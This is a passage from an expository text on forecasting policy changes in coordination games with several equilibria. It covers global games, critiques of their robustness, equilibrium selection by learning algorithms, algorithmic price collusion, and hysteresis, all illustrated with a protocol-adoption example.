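In the second row, the bank loses 0.4 by raising the cost to 0.5. A bank with θ below 0.40 does not value the peg enough to accept that loss, and one with θ above 0.46 faces too small an attack to justify it. Traders who see a cost of 0.5 therefore infer that θ is between 0.40 and 0.46. Each expects the others to stay out, so they all stay out. In the first row, traders ignore any increase, so the bank has no reason to make one, and traders have no reason to infer anything about θ from one.

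Angeletos and colleagues call this a policy trap, because the bank has to do whatever traders expect of a bank that can hold the peg. If they expect an increase to 0.5, raising the cost to 0.4 achieves nothing. Several equilibria remain even if the policy doesn't directly affect traders' payoffs, as when the bank merely burns money in public, or if each trader sees the policy with a small private error.

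The result requires both coordination among traders and a policy that conveys information. If the bank had to set the cost before learning θ, there would be a single equilibrium. Similarly, agents might take a sudden fee cut as a sign that the protocol's operator has seen usage falling or is confident of attracting more users. A cut that follows automatically from a rule published years earlier reveals much less.

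Some predictions hold in every equilibrium. Angeletos and Pavan (2013), in *Selection-free predictions in global games with endogenous information and multiple equilibria*, derive several for a broader class of these games:

- Weaker policymakers are more likely to lose the status quo.
- Policymakers intervene only when they are neither very weak nor very strong.
- Interventions become rare as agents' private information becomes more precise.

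These are statements about probabilities by an observer who doesn't know which equilibrium the agents are playing, and they would not hold if everyone knew θ exactly. Angeletos and Pavan also show that a weak policymaker always does better when free to intervene, so committing to a policy in advance to make the system predictable can leave a policymaker who turns out to be weak worse off.

### Prices and adoption counts

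Public information can come from market prices as well as from policymakers. In Angeletos and Werning's model, traders buy and sell a financial asset before deciding whether to attack the currency. The asset's payout depends on θ, so its price reflects what the traders privately know. Unobserved random changes in supply keep the price from revealing θ exactly.

Traders with better private information trade more heavily on it, which makes the price more informative. In the model, the standard deviation of the error in the price is proportional to the square of the standard deviation of the private errors. Suppose private readings have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the price is as informative as a public estimate with a standard deviation of 0.20. The currency game then has one equilibrium, because 0.20 is above the limit of 0.14 for public information.

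If the standard deviation of the private errors is halved to 0.025, the limit falls to 0.10. A fixed public estimate with a standard deviation of 0.20 would then be even further from producing several equilibria. But the standard deviation of the error in the price also falls, to 0.05, a quarter of its old value. This is below the new limit, so better private information can bring several equilibria back.

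If the asset's payout depends on the size of the attack, there can also be several equilibrium prices. A higher price discourages attacks, and fewer attacks raise the payout, which justifies the higher price. Demand can therefore rise with the price over some range and equal supply at three different prices. A forecaster then cannot use the price as an independent predictor of the outcome, because the price must be predicted too.

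Angeletos and Werning also study agents who see a noisy public measure of how many others are attacking. With private errors of 0.05, their formula guarantees a single equilibrium only if this measure is so noisy that, when half of the agents attack, it shows less than 1% or more than 99% about two times in five. A live count of protocol adopters would be far more accurate, so publishing one is likely to bring several equilibria back.

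Their model lets agents respond to the count while they are still deciding, which is unrealistic if taken literally. Angeletos and Werning get similar results when some agents move early and the rest see a noisy report of those moves. They also point out an exception for prices. If the asset's payout is only loosely connected to θ, the price stays noisy however well informed the traders are, and a single equilibrium returns when private errors are small enough.

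### A defender that nobody sees

Several equilibria can return even without new public information. Lukyanov and Yosifov add one large investor to the currency game who wants the peg to survive. This defender has a private reading of θ and decides in secret, at the same time as the traders, whether to spend money supporting the peg. This support offsets an attack by a share λ of the traders.

The defender supports the peg only when its reading of the economy's strength falls within a middle range. If the economy is very weak, the peg will break even with support, and if the economy is strong, the peg will survive without it. Support is worth paying for only when the defender thinks it is likely enough to determine whether the peg survives.

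The usual argument for a single equilibrium fails because of this interval. Let *b* be the strength below which an undefended peg breaks. Without a defender, the marginal trader's expected gain from attacking falls steadily as *b* rises, so it equals zero at exactly one value of *b*. Secret support reduces that gain by an amount that first rises with *b* and then falls. The reduction is small when *b* is very low because the marginal trader's reading is so low that it expects the peg to break whether or not it is supported. The reduction shrinks again when *b* is higher because the defender thinks support is too unlikely to be decisive.

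In the paper's main example, the reduction is large enough to create two more equilibria:

- Traders' readings have a precision of 8 (a standard deviation of 0.35), and the defender's a precision of 20 (0.22).
- The defender can offset an attack by 80% of the traders (λ = 0.8).
- Support costs 0.71 of what the peg's survival is worth to the defender.
- Attacking costs a trader 0.919 of the gain from a successful attack.
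- Before the readings arrive, θ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1,000.

At *b* = 0.02, the marginal trader would gain 0.061 by attacking an undefended peg, but the defender reduces this by 0.082, so the trader expects a loss. The expected gain is positive when *b* is close to 0 and again at about 0.049, where the defender stops acting. It therefore equals zero once between 0 and 0.02, once between 0.02 and about 0.049, and again at 0.081, where there is no defence.

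The last column of the table is for an economy so weak that the peg would break without support even if nobody attacked.

| Traders attack if their reading is below | Defender acts if its reading is between | Chance that the peg survives at θ = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.94 | −0.49 and −0.13 | 58% |
| −0.56 | −0.24 and −0.16 | 12% |
| −0.41 | never | 0% |

Traders who expect a lot of support attack less, which makes it worthwhile for the defender to act over a wider range of readings. If they expect none, they attack more, and the defender stays out. Public information cannot explain why there are several equilibria, because its precision is only 0.001, and without a defender there would be a single equilibrium at any precision below about 7.

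Lukyanov and Yosifov used computer-checked bounds to prove that there are exactly three equilibria in which all traders use the same cutoff, but they did not rule out equilibria of other forms. They chose the example's numbers to produce this result, not to match a real currency. The example has two equilibria with defence and one without only if the cost of support is between about 0.68 and 0.93. At higher costs the defender never acts, and only one equilibrium remains.

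Secret interventions could cause the same problem in other systems. If a large company might secretly subsidise a protocol that is close to failing, the other agents' decisions depend on how much support they expect. Lukyanov and Yosifov caution that anyone applying the result outside currency crises would need to recheck its conditions.

### When the shape of the errors matters

*Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, 2003) shows that the equilibrium that remains in larger games can depend on the shape of the distribution of private errors. Two forecasters who agree on the payoffs and the size of the errors could therefore make different predictions if one assumes a bell-shaped distribution and the other a skewed one.

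*Characterising Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Basteck, Daniëls and Heinemann, 2013) shows that this is the only modelling choice that affects the prediction when the errors are very small. It doesn't matter whether agents are uncertain about the fee or about the protocol's usefulness, or what the payoffs would be at other fees.

They also list the games in which the shape of the errors never matters. The protocol example is one of them, because it has two actions and all the agents have the same payoffs. The list also includes any two-agent game in which one agent has only two actions. But the shape can matter when three agents have different payoffs, even if each has only two actions. If the 100 agents valued the protocol differently, a forecaster might therefore need to know the exact distribution of their errors.

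Adding actions can also change the prediction in games where the shape of the errors doesn't matter. In an example from Basteck and colleagues, three lenders each decide whether to refinance a company. Keeping the money is worth 1. An unsecured loan pays 0 if neither of the others lends, 2/3 if one does, and 2 if both do. A lender who thinks these three cases are equally likely expects 0.89 from lending, less than the 1 from keeping the money, so nobody lends in the global-game prediction.

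Suppose the company also offers a secured loan, which pays 2/3 if neither of the others lends and at least 4/3 otherwise. By the same calculation, a secured loan is worth 1.11 when the only alternative is not lending, so the lenders move from not lending to secured loans. If the others all lend, with each mix of secured and unsecured loans equally likely, an unsecured loan is worth 1.56 and a secured one 1.44, so the final prediction is that all three make unsecured loans. A policy can therefore change the outcome by adding an option that nobody ends up choosing.

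### Small changes in beliefs about beliefs

All these models specify what each agent believes about the others' information. *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007) examines what happens when a forecaster gets those beliefs slightly wrong. An action is rationalisable if it remains after repeatedly removing every action that is not a best response to any belief about which remaining actions the others will take. Both adopting and not adopting are rationalisable at any commonly known fee between 0 and 1.

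One of their examples, based on Ariel Rubinstein's e-mail game, is the protocol with two agents and a fee of 0.6. Suppose the fee was initially equally likely to be 0.6 or 1.4, and only agent A learns which. If the fee is 0.6, A's computer automatically sends B a message. Each computer confirms every message it receives, and the exchange ends when a message gets lost, which happens to each message with a 50% chance.

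1. At a fee of 1.4, A does not adopt.
2. If B receives nothing, it thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the fee is 1.4, so it doesn't adopt either.
3. If A knows that the fee is 0.6 but gets no confirmation, it thinks there is a two-thirds chance that B received nothing. B therefore adopts with a probability of at most one third, which is not enough to justify the fee.
4. The same reasoning applies after any number of confirmations, so neither agent ever adopts.

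If 1.4 is replaced with −0.2, a subsidy, both agents always adopt. Agent A adopts at −0.2. If B receives no message, B thinks there is a two-thirds chance that A is adopting because of the subsidy, so B adopts too. If A knows that the fee is 0.6 but gets no confirmation, A thinks B is at least two-thirds likely to adopt, which is enough for A to adopt. In both versions, after 20 messages, the agents know the fee, know that the other knows it, and so on for many steps, yet the predictions are opposite. The predictions are also opposite at a fee of 0.4, because 0.4 is also between one third and two thirds.

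Weinstein and Yildiz prove that a small change in agents' beliefs can make any rationalisable action the only rationalisable one. The result holds in any game with finitely many agents and actions, provided that each action is the best one under some conceivable payoffs, whatever the others do. The change may affect only beliefs about beliefs many steps removed, so a forecaster who knows only the first few levels of belief can rely only on predictions that hold for every rationalisable action. In the protocol example, such predictions don't rule out any outcome. In *Robust predictions in infinite-horizon games*, Weinstein and Yildiz extend the result to repeated games.

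### Which beliefs are plausible?

Defenders of global games reply that some of these beliefs are much more plausible than others. Morris, Shin and Yildiz (2016), in *Common belief foundations of global games*, trace the single equilibrium to agents' uncertainty about how their payoffs rank against the others'. This uncertainty fixed the cutoff at 0.5 in the protocol example. If all the agents have it, and are nearly certain that the others do too, only one action is rationalisable, so the forecaster doesn't need to know every level of belief separately.

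The e-mail example is also unlikely if the message system exists. The chance that ten messages in a row arrive is about 1 in 1,000, so a forecaster who knows how the system works can mostly ignore longer exchanges. Weinstein and Yildiz accept that sharper predictions are possible when agents receive their information through a process that everyone understands. They also discuss work by Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris, who allow only changes that leave the original payoffs very likely from the start. At a fee of 0.6, such changes can make "none adopt", the risk-dominant equilibrium, the only prediction, but they cannot do the same for "all adopt".

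In *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, Penta (2013) argues that the critique is often too demanding because it lets agents doubt everything about the payoffs. If a contract limits the fee to between 0.2 and 0.8, for example, agents have no reason to consider fees of 1.4 or −0.2. But this reply also weakens the global-game forecast, which depends on agents considering fees so high or so low that the others' choices wouldn't matter. If they all know that the fee must be between 0.2 and 0.8, and nothing else affects their payoffs, "all adopt" and "none adopt" are both equilibria whatever their readings.

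Anand and König (2026), in *Multiple equilibria?*, still recommend global games to financial regulators as a disciplined way to judge when interventions such as emergency lending or disclosure rules would help. This is reasonable if the regulator can describe where agents get their information. For the protocol, a forecaster could check whether the agents measure running costs separately, whether they all see an adoption count, and whether a large company might step in. The forecast of a 95-point rise has some basis if the agents rely mainly on their own measurements, but very little if the operator posts an exact fee and publishes a live count. In that case, the theory allows adoption to stay near zero or become almost universal, depending on how the agents adjust to what they see.

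## Which outcome do learning algorithms settle on?

Software agents often learn by trial and error, without working out what the other agents know or believe. They try actions, record the reward from each and favour those that did well. A forecaster who knows the learning rule may be able to predict which outcome the agents will settle on, and for some forecasts it is enough to know one general property of the rule.

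### What holds for every no-regret learner

An agent's regret is the amount per round by which the best single fixed action would have beaten what the agent actually earned. A no-regret algorithm brings this amount down towards zero in the long run, whatever the other agents do. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, reviews the standard examples. One of them, exponential weights, chooses each action with a probability that grows exponentially with the action's total past payoff. If there are *k* actions, payoffs lie within a range of width *h*, and the agent can see what every action would have earned, its expected regret after *n* rounds is at most

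2*h*√(ln *k* / *n*).

The protocol has two actions and payoffs within a range of width 1, so the bound falls to 0.01 after about 28,000 rounds.

When every agent uses a no-regret algorithm, the observed distribution of their joint actions approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over joint actions in which no agent would do better on average by committing in advance to one fixed action while the others kept following the distribution. Correlated equilibrium is stricter because each agent must also have nothing to gain by deviating after seeing the action it has been assigned.

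To see why, suppose we draw one round at random from the record. An agent's average payoff from this draw is what it earned per round. If it has no regret, no fixed action would have earned more, which is what the definition requires. But the agents' behaviour need not settle down. Hartline gives a version of rock-paper-scissors in which two players who keep responding to each other's last move cycle through six pairs of moves forever, while the record as a whole converges.

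Anything true of every coarse correlated equilibrium is therefore true of no-regret learners in the long run, under both the old rule and the new one. In 2009 the computer scientist Tim Roughgarden used this to bound traffic delays. Suppose the delay on each road rises linearly with the number of drivers on it. Let *C* be the drivers' total delay and *C*\* the lowest possible total. Now suppose one driver switches to the route they would take in the pattern that achieves *C*\*, while everyone else keeps their current route. The delays that each driver would face after switching alone add up to at most (5/3)*C*\* + (1/3)*C*. Drivers without regret do at least this well on average, so *C* is at most (5/3)*C*\* + (1/3)*C*, and therefore at most 2.5*C*\*.

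A new road changes *C*\* but not the factor of 2.5. If it cuts the lowest possible delay by more than 60%, the actual delay must fall, because 2.5 times the new minimum is less than the old minimum. If the cut is smaller, the guarantee still limits the delay, but the delay might be higher than before.

The protocol has no useful guarantee of this kind. At a fee of 0.4, all the agents might adopt in half the rounds and none in the other half. Each agent would earn 0.3 per round, compared with 0.1 from always adopting and 0 from never adopting, so no agent would have any regret. The same is true for any other division of the rounds, so average adoption can be anything from 0% to 100%, both before and after the fee cut.

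Games that look similar can differ in how much the set of coarse correlated equilibria rules out. In *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026) searched for the coarse correlated equilibria furthest from the ordinary equilibrium when two sellers each choose one of nine prices. When demand falls smoothly as a seller raises its price, they found only prices near the ordinary equilibrium. When the cheaper seller gets all the customers, some coarse correlated equilibria include prices no sensible seller would charge.

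The guarantee can also take a long time to apply to a new rule, because many no-regret algorithms compare total payoffs since they began. Suppose nobody has adopted the protocol for 1,000 rounds at a fee of 0.6. Adopting in every round would have earned each agent a total of −600. If the operator now pays agents 0.1 to adopt and still nobody does, that total rises by 0.1 per round and takes 6,000 rounds to reach zero. Until then, an agent that never adopts has no regret over its whole record, even though adopting has been the better choice since the change.

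Hartline shows that an opponent can exploit this slowness by playing one action for half the game and then switching. Algorithms with no swap regret resist such manipulation. They pass a stricter test, that the agent could not have done better by replacing every use of one action with another. When all the agents pass this test, the record approaches the smaller set of correlated equilibria, which still includes both "all adopt" and "none adopt".

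### Selection by rare errors

If agents occasionally make mistakes, they can move between equilibria, and in the long run they may spend almost all their time at one of them. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the long-run share of time agents spend at it does not shrink to zero as mistakes become rarer. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob developed this approach in 1993, as did Peyton Young.

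Suppose that, in the version of the protocol with exact best responses, one randomly chosen agent at a time revises its choice and picks the worse action with a small probability ε. At a fee of 0.4, an agent gains by adopting if at least 40 of the other 99 do. Moving from "none adopt" to "all adopt" therefore requires 40 agents to adopt by mistake before best responses can bring in the rest, while the reverse move requires 60 agents to leave by mistake before best responses can lead the rest out.

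Young's method extends this comparison to any number of equilibria:

1. Draw a point for each equilibrium, and an arrow from each point to every other. Label each arrow with the smallest number of mistakes needed for that move.
2. For each equilibrium, find the cheapest tree leading to it. A tree is a set of arrows, one leaving each of the other equilibria, that together lead from all of them to the chosen one.
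3. The equilibrium with the lowest total is stochastically stable.

With two equilibria, each tree is a single arrow. At a fee of 0.4, the tree leading to "all adopt" has a resistance of 40 and the one leading to "none adopt" has a resistance of 60, so "all adopt" is stochastically stable. At a fee of 0.6, the resistances are reversed and "none adopt" is stochastically stable. The method therefore predicts that cutting the fee from 0.6 to 0.4 will, in the long run, move the agents from no adoption to universal adoption. It selects the risk-dominant equilibrium here, as the global game did, but for a different reason.

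The agents can strongly favor one equilibrium. At a fee of 0.4, they spend ((1 − ε)/ε)²⁰ times as long at "all adopt" as at "none adopt", where ε is the probability that an agent chooses wrongly. Even when ε is 10%, this ratio is about 10¹⁹.

### How long the agents take to get there

The long-run forecast is of little use if the agents take too long to reach it. The graded version of the protocol gives an estimate of the wait, because the formula P(*m*) already includes errors and makes costly ones rarer. Suppose again that one of *N* agents revises at a time. At a fee of 0.4, the long-run probability that a share *m* of the agents adopts is roughly proportional to exp(*N* × *F*(*m*)), where

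*F*(*m*) = −*m* ln *m* − (1 − *m*) ln(1 − *m*) + 5*m*² − 4*m*.

The first two terms reflect the number of ways to choose which agents adopt. The last two add up the logarithm of the odds of adopting, 10(*m* − 0.4), over every share from 0 to *m*.

*F* is about 0.02 at the lower equilibrium (2.2%), −0.14 at the middle one (33%) and 1.00 at the upper one. Because *F* is by far the highest at the upper equilibrium, the long-run forecast is again adoption. To get there from the lower equilibrium, the agents must pass the middle one. They are roughly exp(0.16*N*) times less likely to be at the middle equilibrium than at the lower one, so the wait grows roughly in proportion to this factor as the number of agents, *N*, increases.

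For 100 agents, exp(0.16*N*) is about 10 million. The actual wait is longer because the agents often come close to 33% and fall back. Adding up the expected time for each step gives the following figures.

| Number of agents | Expected revisions before adoption takes off | Revisions per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 9,600 | about 480 |
| 100 | about 18 billion | about 180 million |

The switch would take 100 agents about 500,000 years if each revised its choice once a day, and nearly six years if each did so once a second. For most groups of this size, 2.2% is therefore the better forecast for any period that matters to the operator. But a group of 20 agents that revise quickly could switch within minutes.

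The calculation assumes that agents err independently. If a fault in shared software made 40% of the agents adopt at the same time, the wait would end immediately.

### When error rates depend on the situation

James Bergin and Barton Lipman objected in 1996 that the selected equilibrium depends on an assumption about errors that nobody had justified. Their theorem implies that rare errors can select any strict equilibrium if the error rates are suitable. In a strict equilibrium, every agent would lose by changing its action alone.

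Suppose agents in the protocol err with probability ε when adoption is low but with the larger probability √ε when it is high, perhaps because they experiment more when they are doing well. At a fee of 0.4, leaving "all adopt" still takes 60 mistakes, but each now counts as half a mistake, for a total of 30. Leaving "none adopt" takes 40, so "none adopt" is now stochastically stable, even though the payoffs are unchanged and errors are still rare.

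A forecaster therefore needs to know why agents experiment. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, study a rule in which agents experiment less when they expect to earn more. Each agent repeats the following steps:

1. It plays a near-best response to its belief about the others' behaviour for many rounds, without changing either.
2. It sometimes tests whether this belief fits what it has seen, and draws a new belief at random if the test rejects the old one.
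3. If the belief passes the test, the agent keeps it, except that with a small probability it explores by drawing a new belief anyway.

The probability of exploring is ξ^*f*(*V*), where *V* is the payoff the agent expects, *f* is a positive, increasing function, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1. For example, if ξ is 0.01 and *f*(*V*) = 1 + *V*, an agent that expects to earn 0 explores after 1% of passed tests, while one that expects to earn 0.6 explores after about 0.06% of them.

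Wang and Wu prove that as ξ shrinks towards zero, the agents spend almost all their time at approximate equilibria that maximise the lowest *f*(*V*) of any agent. The agent with the lowest *f*(*V*) is the most likely to explore. Its new behaviour can make all the other agents' beliefs fail their tests, so a single exploration can break up an equilibrium. The equilibria that last longest are therefore those in which the least satisfied agent is as satisfied as possible. In *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, Yang and Wu (2025) proved an earlier version of this result for games without a changing state.

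In the protocol, every agent is better off when all adopt, so if all the agents use the same *f*, this rule selects "all adopt" at any fee between 0 and 1, including 0.6. The table compares the long-run forecasts for the same payoffs under different ways of learning.

| How the agents learn | Outcome at a fee of 0.6 | Outcome at a fee of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Any no-regret algorithms | Any average adoption | Any average adoption |
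| Best responses, errors equally likely everywhere | None adopt | All adopt |
| Best responses, more errors when adoption is high | None adopt | None adopt |
| Exploration that falls with payoff | All adopt | All adopt |

The fee cut changes adoption by 100 percentage points in the second row and by nothing in the last two.

Agents can also differ in how readily they explore, and this can decide who benefits. Suppose two firms have one equilibrium in which the first earns 3 and the second earns 1, and another in which these payoffs are reversed. If *f*(*V*) = *V* for both firms, the lowest *f*(*V*) is 1 in both equilibria, so the rule doesn't choose between them. If the first firm explores more readily, with *f*(*V*) = *V*/2, the lowest *f*(*V*) is still 1 in the first equilibrium but falls to 0.5 in the second. The rule then selects the first equilibrium, which is better for the firm that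 explores more.

### Steering agents towards an equilibrium

Developers can also change a learning rule to make a particular equilibrium more likely. In policy-gradient learning, each agent repeatedly adjusts its action probabilities slightly to raise its own payoff. If the agents start close enough to a stable equilibrium, they converge to it, so the outcome depends on which basin of attraction they start in.

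Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, added a correction to policy gradients that accounts for how an agent's current behaviour affects what the others will learn. They tested it in the Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a less valuable hare alone. It is an equilibrium for both to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. Ordinary policy gradients led to the stag equilibrium from 27.0% of the 441 starting points in a grid, and the corrected version from 42.6%.

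In the graded protocol, the fee cut similarly widens the range of starting shares that lead to the upper equilibrium, from about a third of all possible shares to two-thirds. The correction, by contrast, changes only how the agents learn, and developers can later remove it. While it is active, it can shift where the agents settle slightly away from the true equilibrium. Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore turn it off once the agents are in the right basin, and ordinary learning takes them the rest of the way. They prove that a small correction that pulls the agents towards the desired equilibrium widens the region from which convergence is guaranteed. Their experiments with neural networks gave noisier results than those with simple games.

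An operator may control only some of the agents. Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang (2026), in *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games*, ask how many agents' attitudes to risk a planner would have to change. In their main example, agents meet in random pairs and choose between A and B. Choosing A earns 4 if the partner also chooses A and 0 otherwise. Choosing B earns 3 against A and 2 against B. Everyone is best off if all choose A, but an agent that maximizes its average payoff chooses A only if more than two-thirds of the others do. If all errors are equally likely, "all B" is therefore stochastically stable.

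A risk-seeking agent gives more weight to the chance of earning 4, so it chooses A at a lower threshold. Let τ_L be the threshold of the unchanged agents, τ_H the threshold of the changed ones, and *p* the share that the planner changes. In a large population, "all A" is the only stochastically stable outcome if

*p* > 2τ_L − 1 and τ_H < max(1 − τ_L, *p*/2).

Tree-counting explains the first condition. If the changed agents are so risk-seeking that they choose A almost whatever the others do, the population can get stuck in a divided equilibrium, in which only the changed agents choose A. To reach "all A" from there, a share τ_L − *p* of the population must switch by mistake. To return, a share 1 − τ_L must do so. Reaching "all A" therefore takes fewer mistakes than leaving it when *p* is above 2τ_L − 1. Making the changed agents even more risk-seeking doesn't help, because the mistakes needed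 to reach "all A" must come from the unchanged agents.

With 100 agents and a threshold of two-thirds, the planner must change at least 34 of them. Adding new risk-seeking agents instead takes at least 51, because the original 100 all keep their old threshold. If the planner makes only about 4% to 33% of the agents highly risk-seeking, the population settles on the divided equilibrium, and the average payoff falls below the 2 that everyone earned before. With 15 changed agents, for example, it is about 1.92.

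The protocol at a fee of 0.6 has the same average payoffs as a game in which each agent meets one other at random, earning 0.4 if both adopt and losing 0.6 if it adopts alone. The threshold is 0.6, so the planner must change more than 20% of the agents, making each willing to adopt when fewer than 40% of the others do. In the long run, this would have the same effect on adoption as cutting the fee to 0.4. If the planner changed only 15% of the agents and made them highly risk-seeking, only they would adopt, and each would lose about 0.45 on average.

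Mohammadi and colleagues do not estimate how long the change would take. In their 100-agent example, changing 34 agents reduces the number of mistakes needed to reach "all A" from 67 to 33. This would make the wait much shorter, but it could still be very long.

### When pricing algorithms keep prices high

Price competition is the best-studied case of equilibrium selection by learning algorithms. Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simulated sellers using Q-learning could learn to charge more than the competitive price, which is the equilibrium price when sellers compete only once. A Q-learning seller keeps a table estimating the long-run profit from each price in each situation, such as each combination of last period's prices. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate, sometimes experiments, and updates only the estimate for the price it charged. The sellers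 in the 2020 study also learned to punish a rival that cut its price.

*Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) gives conditions under which such sellers all keep charging a high price once they stop experimenting. In each seller's table, the high price must have the highest estimate both in the situation where experimentation ends and after a period in which everyone charged the high price. In the second situation, no other price's estimate may exceed the long-run profit from charging the high price forever. The estimates for lower prices then never change, even if they are wrong, because no seller tries those prices.

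The sellers can reach this point by chance. If all the estimates start at zero and both sellers happen to charge the high price in every experimental period, the estimate for that price rises while the others stay at zero, so neither seller discovers that undercutting would be profitable. Chica and colleagues derive a minimum probability for this sequence. For example, suppose two sellers choose between two prices, and each earns 1 per period if both charge the high price and 0.5 if both charge the competitive one. The sellers value next period's profit at 90% of this period's and move their estimates halfway towards each new observation. The parameter that controls randomness in their formula for experimentation is 0.1.

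With these numbers, the chance of locking in the high price is at least 6%, and by the same argument, the chance of locking in the competitive price is at least 5%. Each minimum is based on only one sequence of choices, so the true probabilities may be much higher. Two identical pairs of sellers in identical markets can therefore end up with different prices, depending only on their random experiments.

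A locked-in price may also fail to respond to policy. Suppose a tax halves the profit from the high price after the sellers have stopped experimenting. Each seller's profit estimate for the high price eventually falls by half but stays above the zero recorded for every other price, so both sellers keep charging it. A forecaster who compared the equilibria before and after the tax might wrongly predict a price change.

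When the high price depends on learned punishment, the sellers' behaviour can be an equilibrium. Suppose each seller earns 2 per period at the high price, 3 in a period when it undercuts, and 1 per period after both return to the competitive price. If both would switch permanently to the competitive price after any undercutting, neither gains by undercutting as long as it values next period's profit at least half as much as this period's. But if both would charge the high price whatever happened, each could gain by undercutting, so their behaviour isn't an equilibrium. A forecaster sees the same prices in both cases, because nobody undercuts.

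Wang and Wu reach a stronger conclusion about firms that use their learning rule. In their model, firms repeatedly choose how much to produce, and the price falls as output rises. Producing the competitive amount in every period is always an equilibrium. But if the firms are patient, remember enough past periods and observe one another's output accurately, suitable learning parameters ensure that every stochastically stable outcome is collusive. Every firm then earns more than the lowest competitive profit. If the firms are identical, their profits can come as close as desired to the highest they could earn by acting identically.

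Whether firms can sustain collusion can depend on how many past periods they remember. Suppose two firms have no costs and the price is 1 minus their total output. Each earns about 0.111 per period if they compete and 0.125 if they share the monopoly output equally. A firm that breaks the arrangement can earn about 0.141 for one period, a gain of 0.016. Each period of competition that follows costs it 0.014, so one period of punishment won't deter it, but two will if it is patient. The firms must therefore remember at least two periods to sustain collusion through this kind of punishment.

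The learning rule favours collusion because firms that earn more explore less, and no firm needs to be told to maximise joint profits. However, the firms in Wang and Wu's model must know how the market works and test their beliefs on a common schedule. The method also becomes harder to run as memory grows. Because of these limitations, the result doesn't show that pricing software already in use will collude.

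### When pricing algorithms compete

Other algorithms lead to competitive prices in similar markets. Bichler and colleagues study mean-based algorithms, such as exponential weights, which rarely choose an action whose average past payoff is clearly lower than another's. They prove that these algorithms end up choosing only actions that remain after repeated removal of those that are never a best response. In their models with identical sellers, only the competitive price or prices very close to it remain, even though coarse correlated equilibrium alone would allow much higher prices. The result doesn't narrow the forecast for the protocol, because both adopting and not adopting remain.

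In simulations, Bichler and colleagues also tested algorithms that their proof does not cover. Most reached competitive prices. The main exceptions were Q-learning and identical copies of an algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound). UCB adds a bonus to its estimates for prices it has rarely tried, then charges the price with the highest total. It makes no random choices, so identical copies can test the same prices at the same time. When both lower their prices together, neither learns how many customers it could win by undercutting the other. High prices became much less common with more than three sellers. They also disappeared quickly when the sellers used different algorithms, even if one of them used UCB.

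The outcome also depends on how much the algorithms experiment and how they are trained. Bichler and colleagues cite simulations by Ibrahim Abada and colleagues in which Q-learning sellers that experimented enough did not collude. They also cite a finding by Nicolas Eschenbaum and colleagues that collusion broke down when sellers trained in one market moved to another. But Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, cite experiments in which pre-trained algorithms reached high prices much faster than untrained ones. The effect of pre-training therefore seems to depend on how closely the training conditions resemble the market where the algorithms are used.

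A competitive algorithm can still charge a high price if its rival doesn't compete. In the earlier example, two pricing programs each have a best response of $8 plus a fifth of the other's price, so both charge $10 in equilibrium. If one fixes its price at $15, a no-regret rival will learn to charge $11. A regulator who looked only at the prices might suspect both sellers, although the second is pricing competitively.

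Regulators have proposed banning pricing algorithms from exchanging information, and California and New York passed laws on algorithmic pricing in 2025. Hartline and colleagues argue that banning every valuable exchange of information would conflict with competitive learning. They study equilibria in which information about the other agents doesn't let any agent earn more than it could from one fixed action. Every ordinary equilibrium without a shared signal is of this kind. They prove that for any no-swap-regret algorithm facing an opponent from a broad class, there are games in which the record of play stays a fixed distance away from all such equilibria. In these games, the agents learn something useful about one another from past payoffs alone, and an algorithm that ignored this information would fail the no-swap-regret test. The proof uses specially constructed games, so it doesn't contradict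 the competitive results for standard price competition.

Regulators and forecasters therefore need to know which algorithms the sellers use and how those algorithms behave together. Suppose two sellers run identical copies of UCB and charge high prices, and then one switches to a different algorithm. The simulations by Bichler and colleagues suggest that both prices would fall to the competitive level, even though costs and demand have not changed. The sellers' past responses to cost changes would then be a poor guide to their next one, because one of the sellers no longer uses the same decision rule. This is Lucas's objection again, except that a software update, rather than a new policy, changed the rule.

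## How much do past play and the size of the change matter?

Agents that adjust step by step tend to stay near their old equilibrium for as long as it exists. A forecaster who knows the agents' current equilibrium can therefore expect most policy changes to have a small effect, and a change to have a large effect only if it removes that equilibrium. Two systems that charge the same fee can also have very different levels of adoption because they charged different fees in the past. This dependence on history is called hysteresis, and it can make the effect of a policy change persist after the change is reversed.

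Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. In *Crises*, Morris and Yildiz (2019) cite a laboratory experiment by Julian Romero (2015) on a coordination game whose payoffs changed over time. Participants showed hysteresis in their choices, but they switched before their old equilibrium disappeared.

### The fees at which adoption tips

With exact best responses, "none adopt" is an equilibrium at every fee above 0, so the rule predicts that no cut will work unless the operator pays agents to adopt. In the graded version of the protocol, the lower equilibrium disappears sooner. As the fee falls, the lower and middle equilibria move towards each other, and they merge when the curve P(*m*) only just touches the diagonal. The slope of the curve is 1 at that point, so

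10*m*(1 − *m*) = 1,

which gives *m* = 11.3% or 88.7%. Rearranging the equilibrium condition P(*m*) = *m* gives the fee that goes with each share:

*c* = *m* − ln(*m* / (1 − *m*)) / 10.

The two fees are 0.319, below which only the upper equilibrium exists, and 0.681, above which only the lower one does. The table shows a protocol that starts with almost no adopters and changes its fee six times, leaving the agents time to settle after each change.

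| Fee | Adoption |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25% |
| 0.4 | 2.2% |
| 0.3 | 99.9% |
| 0.4 | 99.7% |
| 0.6 | 97.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.25% |

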